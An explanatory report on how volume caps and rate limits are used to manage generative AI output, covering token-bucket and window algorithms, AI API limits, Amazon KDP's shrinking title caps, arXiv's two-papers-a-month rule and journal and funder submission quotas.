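# Volume caps and rate limits as a tool for governing generative AI output

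## How volume caps and rate limits work

A volume cap limits how many items one person or account may produce, publish or send in a given period. A rate limit does the same over a shorter period, such as by limiting requests per minute. Both work by counting items, so nobody has to judge their content. Booksellers use them on self-published titles, archives on research papers, messaging apps on forwarded messages, and AI companies on customers' requests to their models.

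Network engineers relied on such limits long before generative AI, the software that writes text or makes images on request. Generative AI reduced the effort needed to make things. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes this change at arXiv, an online archive where scientists post their papers. Before AI, there was a "practical limit" on how fast people could produce papers, and volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few submitters far above it. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv also holds back more papers for a closer look than it used to, and its Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that such cases put "a major strain on both the staff and the volunteer moderators".

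*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) calls the traditional paper a proof of work, because a long, polished manuscript suggested months of labour and reviewers relied on that signal. Kostakos argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a reviewing committee can read in a cycle. The essay cites no data, but the asymmetry is hard to dispute. Making an item now takes much less work, while checking it by hand takes as long as before, perhaps longer now that good prose no longer indicates effort. The result is congestion harm, which arises when items together exceed the capacity to review or notice them, even if each is harmless.

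How long this lasts depends on whether checking remains labor-intensive. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) starts from the premise that evaluation is scarce while production is abundant, but its subtitle points to a coming "evaluation abundance". Kostakos would have AI models re-run a paper's code and statistics, leaving people a 1,500-word summary to judge. If that works, much of the case for counting papers goes away, and Boboris presents arXiv's new limit of two submissions a month as a stopgap. Avasthi (2026), a critic of that limit, complains that moderators' spare hours now determine how much science enters the record. That complaint is fair with respect to checking, but even if checking became easy, someone would still have to decide what deserves attention, and Kostakos leaves that decision to people.

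### Five choices

The designer of a limit must decide what it counts, whom it applies to, the time period, the maximum, and what happens to the next item after someone reaches the maximum.

The effect of a limit depends partly on what it counts. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a guide to the company's API (the interface through which programs send requests to an AI model), lists requests, images, minutes of audio and tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. OpenAI also counts unsuccessful requests, so a program gains nothing by repeatedly resending the same one, and arXiv, according to Avasthi, counts rejected papers. Exemptions can matter more than the stated limit. Anthropic's *Rate limits* exempts most input that the company's servers have already stored from an earlier request. A customer with a limit of 2 million input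 tokens a minute can therefore process 10 million if 80% of them are already stored.

A cap gives each person or account it covers an allowance, or quota. Anthropic and OpenAI both count by organisation, so a company's employees share one quota. Databricks lets its business customers set a limit for the whole service, for each user, or for a group whose members share it (*Apply rate limits to model and MCP services*). At arXiv the limit applies to whoever submits the paper, not to every author, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. Any quota per account also encourages multiple-account evasion, where one person opens many accounts to get many quotas.

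Rate limits can differ between customers. An organisation that has bought $5 of OpenAI credit may send the company's leading models 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens a minute, while one that has bought $500 may send 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens. OpenAI also restricts how quickly a customer's traffic may grow. Its rule of thumb is that a customer already sending a million input tokens a minute should add no more than 50% every 15 minutes, which still allows a fivefold increase within an hour.

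When a user reaches the limit, an AI service usually refuses the request and returns an error with the code 429, often with the number of seconds to wait. A gentler option is to delay the request. *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (2026) describes a system in which a program must get permission from a gate before each call to an outside service. If the call would exceed the limit, the gate returns a waiting time, and the program frees its place for other work and tries again later. A platform can also charge for items above the quota, or send them to a person for review, as OpenAI suggests to developers whose own users exceed a limit. Delay moves items to a later hour without reducing the total, as long as demand eventually slackens. Charging favours those with money, and review uses some of the human time that the limit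 is meant to save.

### The token bucket

Many services enforce their limits with an algorithm called the token bucket. The tokens in its name are permissions and have nothing to do with text, so "credits" is a clearer word for them. freeCodeCamp, a site for people learning to program, explains the procedure in four steps, which come to this:

1. Each account has a bucket, which starts full with *b* credits.
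2. When an item arrives, it uses up one credit and passes.
3. If the bucket is empty, the service refuses the item.
4. New credits arrive at a constant rate *r*, whether or not anyone is sending, but the bucket never holds more than *b*.

As *Traffic Shaping with the Token Bucket Algorithm* points out, the size of the bucket controls the largest burst and the refill rate controls the average. It is easy to see why. Take any stretch of time *t*. The bucket holds at most *b* credits at the beginning, and at most *rt* more arrive before the end. Each item costs one credit, so at most

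*b* + *rt*

items can pass.

Suppose the bucket holds 10 credits and refills at 2 a minute. A user can send ten items at once. The service refuses the eleventh, then allows one every 30 seconds. After five minutes the total is at most 10 + 2 × 5 = 20. After an hour it is at most 130, or just under 2.2 a minute, so the initial burst matters less over time. Unused credits accumulate only up to the limit of 10. An account that sends nothing all night has ten credits in the morning, while an unlimited bucket would hold nearly a thousand.

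The same advertised rate can allow different numbers of requests. Anthropic, which uses the token bucket algorithm, warns customers that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second. If credits refill at one a second, a bucket that holds one credit allows at most 61 requests in a minute, while a bucket that holds 60 allows a customer who has been idle to send 120.

*Rate Limiting, Cells, and GCRA* describes a similar algorithm from older telephone and data networks, which could either delay or drop traffic above the limit. The algorithm stores a single time for each sender instead of a count of credits. Each item that passes moves that time later by an amount that depends on how much of the limit the item uses, and a sender must wait if its stored time is too far ahead of the clock.

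Real enforcement is looser than the formula. Databricks records usage only after it has sent a response, so several requests that arrive together can all get through before the count updates. Its servers also apply the limit separately. Over longer periods the average settles at the configured rate, which is good enough for controlling costs but may not be for stopping a short, damaging burst.

### Fixed and rolling windows

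A simple method is to count items within a time window and refuse any beyond the limit. A fixed window follows the calendar. Under Anthropic's monthly spending cap, for example, a customer who reaches the cap must wait until midnight UTC on the first of the next month or obtain a higher limit. A rolling window covers a set period up to the present, such as the last 30 days.

Fixed windows allow bursts where one window ends and the next begins. Under a limit of two items per calendar month, a person can submit two on 31 October and two more on 1 November, which is four in two days under a rule that most people would read as one a fortnight. A rolling window prevents this. A credit bucket also prevents these short bursts but allows a little more over a month, because a user can empty a full bucket and then use the refill.

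| Ways to enforce "two a month" | Most items in any two days | Most items in any four weeks | When the allowance returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar month | 4 | 4 | On the first of the month |
| Rolling 30 days | 2 | 2 | 30 days after each item |
| Bucket of 2 credits, one new credit every 15 days | 2 | 3 | Every 15 days, up to 2 credits |

Platforms still use fixed windows because they are easy to explain and run. The platform keeps one counter per account, and everyone knows the date it resets. But because all accounts reset on the same date, all the users who were waiting can submit that morning. A platform trying to protect reviewers who work through a steady queue would do better to stagger the reset dates or use a rolling window.

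### Why AI services count tokens

A limit on the number of books or papers treats all items as equal, which is roughly accurate for a moderator's workload but very inaccurate for a computer running a language model. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares a client whose requests are 2,000 tokens each with one whose requests are 200. If the server handles the same number of requests from both, it processes ten times as much text for the first. The type of token also matters. A model can read input tokens in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time, so output usually takes more server time than input. The paper gives the two different weights when measuring how much service a client has received.

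AI companies apply several limits at once, and whichever the customer reaches first takes effect. In OpenAI's example, a customer limited to 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute sends 20 requests of 100 tokens each. That is only 2,000 tokens, but the customer has used up the minute's requests. Anthropic sets separate limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens.

Even token counts measure the load on hardware only roughly. Cunningham (2026), in *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms*, notes that token quotas treat all tokens alike, although two requests can differ about tenfold in the processor time and memory they need, depending on their length and the model's design. A long conversation occupies memory for as long as it runs, even if it produces tokens slowly. Cunningham proposes limiting memory and simultaneous requests as well as tokens.

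### Generation, publication and distribution

A limit can apply to generating, publishing, or spreading content. The choice determines who can impose the limit and what content escapes it.

Caps at generation are applied by the company running the AI model, which limits how much text or how many images each customer can produce. These caps act earliest, and the company already counts output for billing. But they cover only that company's customers, who can switch to a competitor or download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can run on their own hardware, beyond the developer's control.

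A cap at publication limits how much a bookshop or an archive accepts from each person. It applies regardless of which model, if any, produced the work, so the platform doesn't need to detect AI writing, and people who write everything without AI face the same limit. Someone with more to publish can take the rest elsewhere.

A limit on distribution, such as a ceiling on forwarded messages or bulk email, restricts how many people an item reaches. It is the only one of the three limits that affects a single item copied a million times. A cap on generation, even one message a day, would not limit how widely people shared that message.

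### Rationing computers and preventing harm

AI companies give different reasons for their limits. Anthropic says its limits are meant to "mitigate misuse and manage capacity". OpenAI lists preventing abuse, ensuring fair access and managing server load, but its example of abuse, an attacker flooding the API to disrupt the service, is also a load problem. Databricks mentions only capacity and costs.

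Whether a rate limit reduces the amount of machine-written text depends on the kind of limit, and limits that ration computing power can increase total output. When an AI server accepts every request that currently fits in memory, the answers use up the remaining memory as they grow, and the server has to evict unfinished requests. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) reports a simulation with 20,000 requests arriving at 300 a second. A cap of five new requests per processing cycle eliminated all 2,232 evictions, cut the average delay by 18.9% and increased the work completed per second by 28.3%.

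The two purposes also require different limits when servers are quiet, because a limit meant to prevent harm has to hold even when there is capacity to spare. Sheng and colleagues criticise fixed limits on requests per minute because they hold back busy clients even when processors are idle. Their alternative keeps a running total for each client and next serves whoever has received the least, so nobody can crowd out the others and no capacity is wasted. This is plainly better than a fixed cap for sharing scarce processors, but it would be useless against spam. With nobody else in the queue, a spammer could generate as much as the machines could produce.

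The size of the limits also suggests that they are designed for a business selling computing time, not for preventing harm. On the lowest of Anthropic's standard tiers, a customer can generate 100,000 tokens a minute with Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest generally available model. That is about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. The tier's spending cap of $500 a month would probably stop a customer writing at that rate before long, but higher tiers raise the cap to $200,000, and customers with individual contracts have no monthly cap. These limits would hardly slow down someone filling a website with fake reviews. Other rules on the same pages look more like protection against harm. Anthropic gives new organisations lower limits until they have built up a history, partly to prevent fraud. OpenAI advises developers to set daily, weekly or monthly limits for each of their own users,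 and to consider reserving automated posting for customers they trust.

Volume caps and rate limits count items, whereas content moderation has to judge each one. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, cites the principle that companies should let automated systems remove posts or suspend accounts only with sufficiently high confidence in those systems' accuracy. An automated count easily meets that standard, because there is seldom doubt about whether a paper is someone's third this month. But a count doesn't measure quality. A cap of two papers a month blocks an excellent third paper and allows two worthless ones, so moderators still have to judge whatever passes.

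Some platforms combine content review with rate limits. On the forum LessWrong, moderators read a user's contributions and may then restrict that user to, say, one comment every three days. Enforcing the limit only requires counting comments. A comment under the post *What's with all the bans recently* defends such limits as milder than a ban, since the restricted users can still join discussions of their own posts and complain about the restriction.

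## Amazon's limit on self-published books

Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) is Amazon's self-publishing service. An author uploads a manuscript and a cover and sets a price, and Amazon sells the book as a download or prints copies to order. Amazon does not commission or edit the books, and listing one costs almost nothing.

In September 2023 Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) announced on its community forum that it was "lowering the volume limits we have in place on new title creations". Publishers Weekly reported the new maximum as three titles a day. KDP said it had not seen a spike in its publishing numbers and was acting to protect against abuse. It expected the change to affect very few of those who publish through the service, and promised to notify them and let them ask for an exception. Earlier that month it had begun requiring users to tell KDP about AI-generated text, images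 and translations.

KDP was reluctant to publish the number. According to the Authors Guild (2023), an American writers' organisation, the announcement left it out, and KDP confirmed the figure of three only after the press had reported it. The Alliance of Independent Authors also asked, and its Self-Publishing Advice Center reported that KDP was deliberately withholding the number so that it could watch what happened and adjust. Secrecy also keeps people from planning to hit the maximum exactly, but it means that an honest publisher with a large batch of books has to guess the limit.

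Reports differ on whether KDP had a limit before 2023. Holloway (2026), in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*, dates the first limit to that year. But Gizmodo's *Amazon Restricts Authors to Self-Publishing Three Books a Day* reports that Amazon told the Guardian a higher limit already existed, and the Authors Guild also wrote that limits were not new to KDP. Amazon's announcement supports this account because it said the company was lowering its limit. Amazon would not disclose the old limit, so outsiders cannot calculate the size of the cut.

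### From three a day to two a week

KDP later replaced the daily limit with a limit of ten titles a week, a change that Holloway dates to 2025. Amazon KDP's help page *Create a Book* says the service limits how many titles a person can create "at the same time and within a specific period of time", to ensure "a positive customer experience", but does not give the figure. It invites anyone who regularly creates a large number of titles to ask about an exception. The figure of ten appears in press reports, including *Who Is Blake Whiting?*, an article by the science writer Andrew Lawler in The American Scholar.

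The old limit of three books a day allowed 21 a week, so the new limit of ten a week cut the maximum by about half. However, a publisher can now add all ten books in a single day, which the daily limit prevented.

KDP made its largest cut on 21 September 2026, reducing the maximum to two titles per format per week. The formats are e-book, paperback and hardback, so an author with two finished books can still publish both in all three. The rule applies only to new titles, and Amazon said its purpose was "a positive publishing experience for all authors". Holloway thinks the real reason has always been the growing number of AI-generated titles.

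The count uses a fixed window that resets every Sunday at midnight UTC, so a publisher can add two e-books late on Saturday and two more a few minutes later. The rule also counts each format separately. Read literally, it would let someone publish two works only as e-books, two others only as paperbacks and two more only as hardbacks, for a total of six different books in a week. Few people would choose to sell books that way, but someone filling the shop with generated titles might.

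KDP's rules on AI did not change with the cap. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compares 94 archived copies of KDP's content guidelines with the current page and finds the same disclosure rule throughout. (Entangled Text sells AI writing software, but anyone can repeat the comparison.) Amazon does not publish these disclosures, so shoppers can't use them to avoid generated books. The cap applies regardless of what the author discloses.

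Another bookseller, Rakuten Kobo, refuses books individually. Holloway reports that Kobo's Michael Tamblyn spoke of turning down 45% of the titles people tried to upload, partly to give staff more time for human authors. Amazon's cap doesn't require anyone to judge individual books but, as Holloway notes, it is bad news for a writer with a large backlist. Unless KDP grants an exception, a writer who has recovered the rights to 30 old novels needs 15 weeks to reissue them as e-books.

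### How many books arrived

The best public figures on the number of new books come from *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, a working paper by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), revised in May. They used Amazon's search page to count new English-language e-books by month in all 30 of its categories from January 2020 to December 2025, and found about ten million. Releases held steady at around 100,000 a month until mid-2022. They rose during 2023 and 2024, then faster in 2025, and passed 300,000 a month late that year. Much of the fastest growth was in nonfiction. Between the busiest months of 2022 and 2025, new travel books increased ninefold and self-help books more than fivefold.

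KDP's statement in 2023 that it had seen no spike is therefore less surprising than it sounds. Most of the increase came later.

To estimate how many of the new books were machine-written, Reimers and Waldfogel drew a random sample of 331,360 titles and ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of them through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. A second sample, which followed individual authors, brought the number of books tested above 50,000. They counted a book as AI-written if Pangram flagged any of the preview. The share of AI-written books was close to zero through 2022, then rose to 30% during 2023 and 45% during 2024, and passed 60% during 2025.

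Detectors make mistakes, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of readers' suspicions in book reviews, warns that their accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text. Reimers and Waldfogel have a way to check the AI share without a detector. If people had kept publishing 100,000 books a month without AI, then at 300,000 a month the other 200,000, or 67%, would be due to AI, which is close to the share Pangram found.

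Amazon said that its internal metrics did not show that level of growth, but it would not share them, according to a New York Times report relayed by FlowingData (2026). Both could be right if Amazon was describing KDP alone, because the search page covers all e-books on Amazon, including those from ordinary publishers. The search also finds only books that are still listed, so if Amazon had removed many older titles, the counts for the early months would be too low and the growth would look too steep. But steady removals should also have produced a rising line before 2022, and the line is flat. Until Amazon publishes its own numbers, the economists' count is the better evidence.

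Reimers and Waldfogel found that registrations of ISBNs, the standard numbers that identify books, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. Many self-publishers never obtain an ISBN, so the decline is weak evidence about Amazon. In 2025, however, the number of self-published American titles with ISBNs rose by 38.7% to more than 3.5 million, according to figures in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

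### Who reads them

Most AI books have few readers. Amazon doesn't publish sales, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings, which tracks sales closely. The AI books in their sample averaged 5.9 ratings and the others 81.9, partly because the AI books were newer. After adjusting for age, category and month of release, they estimated the difference at 61%. The difference narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

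Less successful authors were also more likely to use AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, only a little over a third of the gap remained. So a publisher who gives up AI because of the cap would probably not start writing books that many people want.

The economists also estimated what the AI books were worth to readers. Their measure is consumer surplus, the benefit that buyers get beyond what they pay. They compared each year's new releases with the same releases minus the AI books, and found that the AI books raised consumer surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. In their model, the surplus from a set of books is proportional to

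ln [ 1 + ( Σ exp( *δ* / (1 − *σ*) ) )^(1 − *σ*) ]

where the sum runs over all the books, *δ* is the appeal of each book, inferred from its ratings, and *σ* is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when books are closer substitutes for one another. The main estimates use *σ* = 0.443. With *σ* = 0.75, the gain in 2025 is only 3.2%, because a new book then mostly replaces another that the reader would have liked almost as much. With *σ* = 0.25 it is 9.8%.

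This result is weaker evidence against a cap than it seems. Every book adds a positive amount to the sum, so an extra book always raises the surplus, however bad it is. The formula leaves out the time readers spend looking through books they don't want, and congestion harm is largely that lost time. The calculation does show that the benefit is small. Tripling the number of new books gave readers about 7% more value from them, even with search costs set at zero.

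Reimers and Waldfogel looked separately for harm to human authors and found little. Books without detected AI text attracted about as many ratings as before, and authors active before 2023 released more books afterwards.

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied sales and found worse results. They ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels in popular genres such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They then matched the books to daily Amazon sales from a large publisher's records.

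| Share of the text detected as AI | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues found a lower AI share than the economists did. They studied only fiction and left out titles that had hardly sold, which probably removed many generated books. Over the period, books with more than 25% AI text grew from almost none of the sales to about a fifth, and one of them sold 80,431 copies in a year.

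In the study's sample, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold from the beginning of 2023 to the beginning of 2026, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. The first figure should be read with caution because the sample contains no books from before 2023. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the stock of books in the sample would have grown 13-fold by the thirteenth quarter.

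Comparing books by their revenue up to 90 days after release avoids this problem. Average revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres between books released in 2023 and those released in 2025. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so poor sales of books with AI text are not the only reason the average dropped. The exception was the group that includes fantasy and horror, where revenue per human-written book rose by 35%. AI text reached that group last and was least common there.

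The pattern fits crowding, though the researchers call it observational. Genres differ in many ways, and a change in fashion could also lift fantasy and depress romance. The pattern is also consistent with Reimers and Waldfogel. Established authors can release more books and keep their readers overall while earning less from each book, and a genre can suffer losses that disappear in an average over 30 categories. If crowding is the cause, the harm comes from the number of books, which a cap at least targets.

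### How many publishers the limit affects

A limit of ten titles a week allows about 43 a month. At that rate, roughly 6,900 accounts could have published all of the 300,000 new e-books that appeared on Amazon each month in late 2025.

| Limit | Most titles a month per account | Accounts that could supply 300,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Three a day (2023) | 91 | 3,300 |
| Ten a week (2025) | 43 | 6,900 |
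| Two per format a week (2026), e-books only | 8.7 | 34,600 |

These are the smallest numbers of accounts that could produce that many books. The real number is certainly much larger, because most people who publish a book don't publish another the same week. A hundred thousand accounts publishing three books a month each would also produce 300,000, and none would come near any of the three limits. A cap removes only the titles each publisher would have added beyond it. If nearly all the growth comes from people who publish a book or two a month, a cap of ten a week barely reduces it.

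Chakrabarty and colleagues identified 385 authors who released more books with substantial AI text after their first one. Of these, 287 increased their monthly output. The top quarter produced 60.5% of the later AI books, so output was uneven but not confined to a few very prolific authors. The most prolific released dozens of books a year, while a limit of ten a week allows 520 a year and even the September 2026 limit allows 104 e-books. The study counts books by the name on the cover and may miss books outside its sample, so some of these people may publish more than the figures show. Still, the typical AI author in this market seems to publish far fewer books than the old limits allowed.

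In one of the best-known and more extreme cases, mentioned by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a romance writer identified as "Coral Hart" reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold around 50,000 copies. That is about four books a week, which would have stayed within both the three-a-day and ten-a-week limits if Hart had spread them out. A limit of two a week would have cut the total by about half if all the pen names shared an account.

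Bill Johns, a former cybersecurity consultant who retired in 2024 and had time to spare, is another example. He aimed to publish the weekly maximum. In 2026 Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, discovered an AI-generated biography of herself on Amazon. Kaspersky's *Into the rabbit hole* recounts that she couldn't trace its author, but her search led her to Johns, whose author page listed 445 books. Six Colors' *Unauthorized AI biographies are all over Amazon* quotes him telling Hill that toiling over a book paragraph by paragraph "doesn't make economic sense".

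If Johns began after retiring, his 445 books by July 2026 average between three and six a week. So even a man who treated the limit as a target averaged well below ten a week, although the limit may have held him back in his busiest weeks. A limit of two a week would have restrained him almost all the time.

Lawler could find no historian named "Blake Whiting" and describes Whiting as an AI persona run by someone unknown. In one week in the autumn of 2025, Whiting published 13 books on archaeology and history, three more than Amazon's stated limit. The books seem to draw on some of Lawler's own reporting. An Amazon spokesperson declined to comment on them.

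Lawler presents this as a failure of enforcement, and it looks like one, but there are other explanations, which Amazon could confirm or rule out. KDP grants exceptions to its limit, and this may have been one. Whoever is behind Whiting may have used two accounts, which is profitable as long as the extra account costs less than the extra books earn. There may also have been no breach. If the ten-title limit reset on a fixed day, as the present one does, a publisher could add 20 books within seven days by starting just before the reset. KDP's limit applies to the creation of titles, so books created over several weeks could be published together.

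The Whiting books also show that a cap does little about a single harmful book. One of them is evidently modeled on *1177 B.C.* by the archaeologist Eric Cline, who calls the imitation "a complete rip off" while admitting that it reads beautifully and is accurate. His complaint would be the same if Whiting had published only that book. Hill's biography, too, would fit under any cap Amazon might set.

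### The market without a limit

Releases tripled while Amazon had a limit in place, but that doesn't show the limit failed, because nobody knows how many books people would have published without it.

The economists' graph would look the same whether or not Amazon's limit was keeping books out. It shows 300,000 titles a month in late 2025, when each publisher was limited to ten a week. If no publisher wanted to exceed ten, the limit had no effect, and the total would have been 300,000 without it. But if 2,000 publishers were at the limit, and each would otherwise have added 100 titles a month instead of 43, the limit was keeping out about 113,000 titles a month, and the total would have been around 413,000 without it.

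Comparing the months before and after each change doesn't isolate the limit's effect. Amazon tightened its limit as AI books multiplied, so lower limits coincided with larger numbers of books. Language models also improved throughout these years, and more people learned to use them. Releases grew fastest in 2025, the year Amazon lowered its limit to ten a week, but the lower limit can't plausibly explain that growth.

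A limit can also have effects that don't show up in a count of new books. The Self-Publishing Advice Center expected the 2023 limit to stop human moderators from "getting absolutely flooded" and give them time to look at individual cases. If it did, Amazon would have found fraudulent books faster, but it publishes nothing about how quickly it finds them. Some would-be spammers may have given up when they learned of the limit, while others took their books to rival shops. Nobody knows how many books the limit deterred, or how many Amazon would have deterred by charging a fee for each title instead.

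Amazon could settle much of this from its own records by counting how many accounts added one title in a given week, how many added two, and so on up to ten. If the counts declined smoothly and almost no accounts reached ten, the limit had very little effect. A cluster of accounts at exactly ten would mean that many publishers had wanted to add more. Economists use the same method to study how people respond to tax thresholds.

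The cut of September 2026 gives outsiders their best chance so far to measure the limit's effect, because it lowered the maximum number of e-books by 80% overnight. Anyone can repeat Reimers and Waldfogel's search for the months before and after. A sharp drop in October, especially in categories such as travel where AI books are most common, would be good evidence that heavy publishers had supplied a large part of the surge in new books. If the total barely changed, either there were never many such publishers or they had opened more accounts, and only Amazon could tell which.

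## arXiv's two-a-month limit and the journal quotas of 2026

Unlike Amazon, which can sell a book that nobody at the company has read, arXiv has a volunteer moderator look at every paper before posting it. Moderators check that each paper is original, substantive research and belongs in its subject category, but they don't review it as a journal would.

arXiv used to leave it to individual moderators to slow down people who sent too many papers, as Gault (2026) reports for the technology site 404 Media. Since 1 October 2026 one rule has covered everyone. A person may submit two new papers per calendar month and, under a limit that arXiv already had, may have no more than three active at a time. Rejected papers count, so a careless submission uses up half the submitter's quota for the month, but co-authors keep theirs. Revisions of a paper have a separate limit of one a week, which begins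 after the fifth version.

The limit on active papers matters most when arXiv is slow to make decisions. If "active" means waiting for a decision, as it seems to, someone with three papers on hold can't submit a fourth even in a new month.

arXiv's monthly submissions took eight years to double from their level of 9,869 in September 2016, and then only two more to almost double again. Growth went from about 10% a year to about 40%. In the category for artificial intelligence, submissions grew more than sixfold in those last two years, as Avasthi notes. Boboris reports that other open repositories are also receiving more papers per author.

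arXiv's argument for limiting individuals is that a relatively small proportion of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, made this claim in a statement to 404 Media but gave no figures for the share. Other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result of the extra work.

arXiv also complains of "salami" papers, where researchers slice one study into several articles. A cap suits that problem well, because someone with only two submissions a month has a reason to put the slices back together.

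Gault lists several measures that came before the cap. In late 2025 arXiv stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had been enough before. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop. The endorsement rule should help enforce the cap, since anyone who wants extra accounts now needs somebody to vouch for them.

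Avasthi objects that a researcher with AI tools, an automated laboratory and agents that run analyses overnight can get from a question to a result in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions. A limit of two papers a month could well hold such a researcher back. They could combine several results in one paper, but would then have to publish some of them later.

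### The first month

Submissions rose despite the limit, and arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September. October has one more day than September but the same number of weekdays, so the calendar explains little of the rise. arXiv announced the limit on the day it took effect, so people did not rush to submit in September to beat it.

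At the average pace of the previous two years, submissions would have grown by a little under 3% in a month, so October shows no sign of a slowdown. The cap should have had its largest effect that month. Someone with three papers ready in October had to hold one back until November, but in later months, papers held over from the month before partly replace the ones that authors hold back.

One month is still a poor test of the cap. Submissions vary with the academic year and conference deadlines, so it would be fairer to compare the change from September to October with the same change in earlier years. As with Amazon's books, nobody knows what the total would have been without the cap.

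If arXiv enforced the limit strictly, October's total means that at least 21,076 different people submitted papers that month. Suppose a quarter of September's papers, about 10,000, had been somebody's third or later that month. The cap would then have reduced the total to around 30,000 unless other people submitted 12,000 more, and it is unlikely that so many new authors appeared in a single month. More likely, either papers above the limit were a small part of the total, or co-authors took over submitting them.

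Neither possibility contradicts Dietterich. A few hundred people who each send ten bad papers would add only a few thousand to the total, but those papers could take far more of the moderators' time than 30,000 routine ones. So the cap could succeed even if submissions keep rising. Waiting times or the number of support tickets would be a better measure than submission counts. In September there was about one ticket for every four or five papers. If that ratio has fallen since, the cap is probably helping.

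### Journals, conferences and funders

Journals have set much lower limits because several people spend hours on each paper sent out for review. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) allows a person three submissions in any rolling twelve-month period, as author or co-author. A person can request a waiver for a fourth once per calendar year. The journal forbids extra profiles, and authors must declare that they are all within the limit. The rule took effect on 4 November 2026, and papers submitted earlier don't count.

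The journal's submissions had risen by 19% in a year, and one scholar had sent the editors six manuscripts in four months. The editors expect the cap to keep out almost nothing worth publishing, since they know of nobody in recent years who has published more than three articles in the journal within twelve months. That doesn't quite follow, because a scholar might submit six papers and have only the fifth accepted, and the cap would have kept that paper out. The argument works only if scholars can tell which of their papers are best.

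There is some evidence that authors can tell which of their own papers are best. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, cites two studies of computer scientists. In one, authors were overconfident, giving their papers a median 70% chance of acceptance at a conference that accepted about 25%. But in the other, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. A quota only requires authors to rank their papers. arXiv relies on this ability when it hopes authors will submit only their best work.

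Limits of this kind are older than ChatGPT. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces them at AI conferences back to 2018, when the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence allowed each author ten papers. It cut the number to six in 2020 and raised it to eight in 2021. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had no limit when Cao and colleagues wrote, but in September 2026 it announced one for its 2027 meeting.

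Funders limit applications too. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has accepted no more than six applications per principal investigator per calendar year since 25 September 2025, including renewals, resubmissions and revisions. 2026 is the first full calendar year under the limit, so complete years can't yet be compared. The European Research Council tried restricting resubmissions instead, after the load on each panel had grown from 50–150 proposals to more than 250. It partly backed down when researchers protested.

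The limits reported by Cao and colleagues, Lawford and Shah vary a good deal, even within one field.

| Where | Most submissions | Period | Who uses up quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 | Calendar month | The submitter |
| American Journal of Political Science | 3, or 4 with a waiver | Rolling 12 months | Every author |
| Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory | 3, with at most 2 desk rejections | Calendar year, from 2027 | Every author |
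| The Accounting Review | 8 first-round submissions | Rolling 24 months | Every author |
| VLDB (databases) | 12, and no more than 2 a month | Year | Every author |
| KDD 2025 (data mining) | 7 | One conference | Every author |
| CVPR 2026 (computer vision) | 25 | One conference | Every author |
| NIH grants | 6 | Calendar year | The principal investigator |

The public administration journal sets a separate limit on desk rejections, in which an editor turns a paper down without sending it to reviewers. This penalises authors who send it hopeless papers. arXiv does something similar, but milder, by counting the papers it rejects toward its limit.

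### When one author is over the limit

Most research papers have several authors, so a limit per person needs a rule for counting joint papers. Under arXiv's rule, a team of five can post ten papers a month if its members take turns submitting them, as telescoper expects large collaborations to do. The political science journal's rule allows the same five people three papers a year in total if they write everything together.

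Members of a huge physics collaboration can take turns submitting papers without doing harm, because their papers were not the problem. The practice matters more if a prolific author can find friends who will submit papers on request. Those friends would have to use their own quotas, which should limit how many agree.

Counting every author closes that loophole but can hurt people who have submitted very little. Cao and colleagues describe the procedure that several conferences use. The organisers take papers in the order they arrive and reject any paper with an author who has already reached the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and a professor is an author of 26 papers, the last of which is a student's only submission. The conference rejects that paper, which leaves the professor with 25 submissions and the student with none. The student may have needed the paper to get into graduate school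 or finish a thesis. Rejecting any of the other 25 instead would not have hurt the student. The procedure also gives students a reason to race to submit before their shared professor reaches the limit.

Under arXiv's rule, the student could simply submit the paper.

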